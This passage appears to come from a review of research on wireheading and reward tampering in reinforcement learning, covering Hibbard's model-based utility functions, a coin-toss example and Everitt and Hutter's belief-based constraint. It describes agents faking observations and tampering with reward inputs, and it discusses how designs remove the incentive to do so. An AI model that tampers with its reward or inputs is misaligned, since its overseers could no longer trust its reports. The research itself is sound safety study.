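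The same change would help the curious agent with a task. Suppose its task reward depends on whether B actually landed heads. After one heads, looking at the next toss is worth 0.82 in task reward plus 0.21 in information gain. Faking the result is worth only 0.82, because the agent knows that a faked result doesn't affect the coin. As the information gain fades, the advantage of looking shrinks towards zero, but faking never becomes the better choice.

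*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly concludes that rewards based on an agent's beliefs can solve the problem of tampering with the inputs to the reward function. However, the agent's history must contain enough evidence to show whether it has done the task. A designer can encourage the agent to gather that evidence by giving the reward only when success is clear.

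Hibbard acknowledges that the two examples don't prove that all agents of this kind avoid self-deception. He also notes that a designer must describe the things that matter before the agent has learned its model, and the agent must then find something in the model that matches the description. This could fail even for a goal such as keeping a particular person healthy. Another limit he gives is that if the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, the agent can predict everything without looking. It then no longer has a reason to keep its observations accurate, and neither does a knowledge-seeker with nothing left to learn.

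The method also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves trying to dry their hair.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that uses rewards to learn which utility function it should have, instead of trying to maximize the rewards themselves. A constraint on its actions removes the incentive to wirehead. They define this constraint in terms of the agent's beliefs, so a designer doesn't have to list every action that counts as wireheading. However, those beliefs must be safe from tampering.
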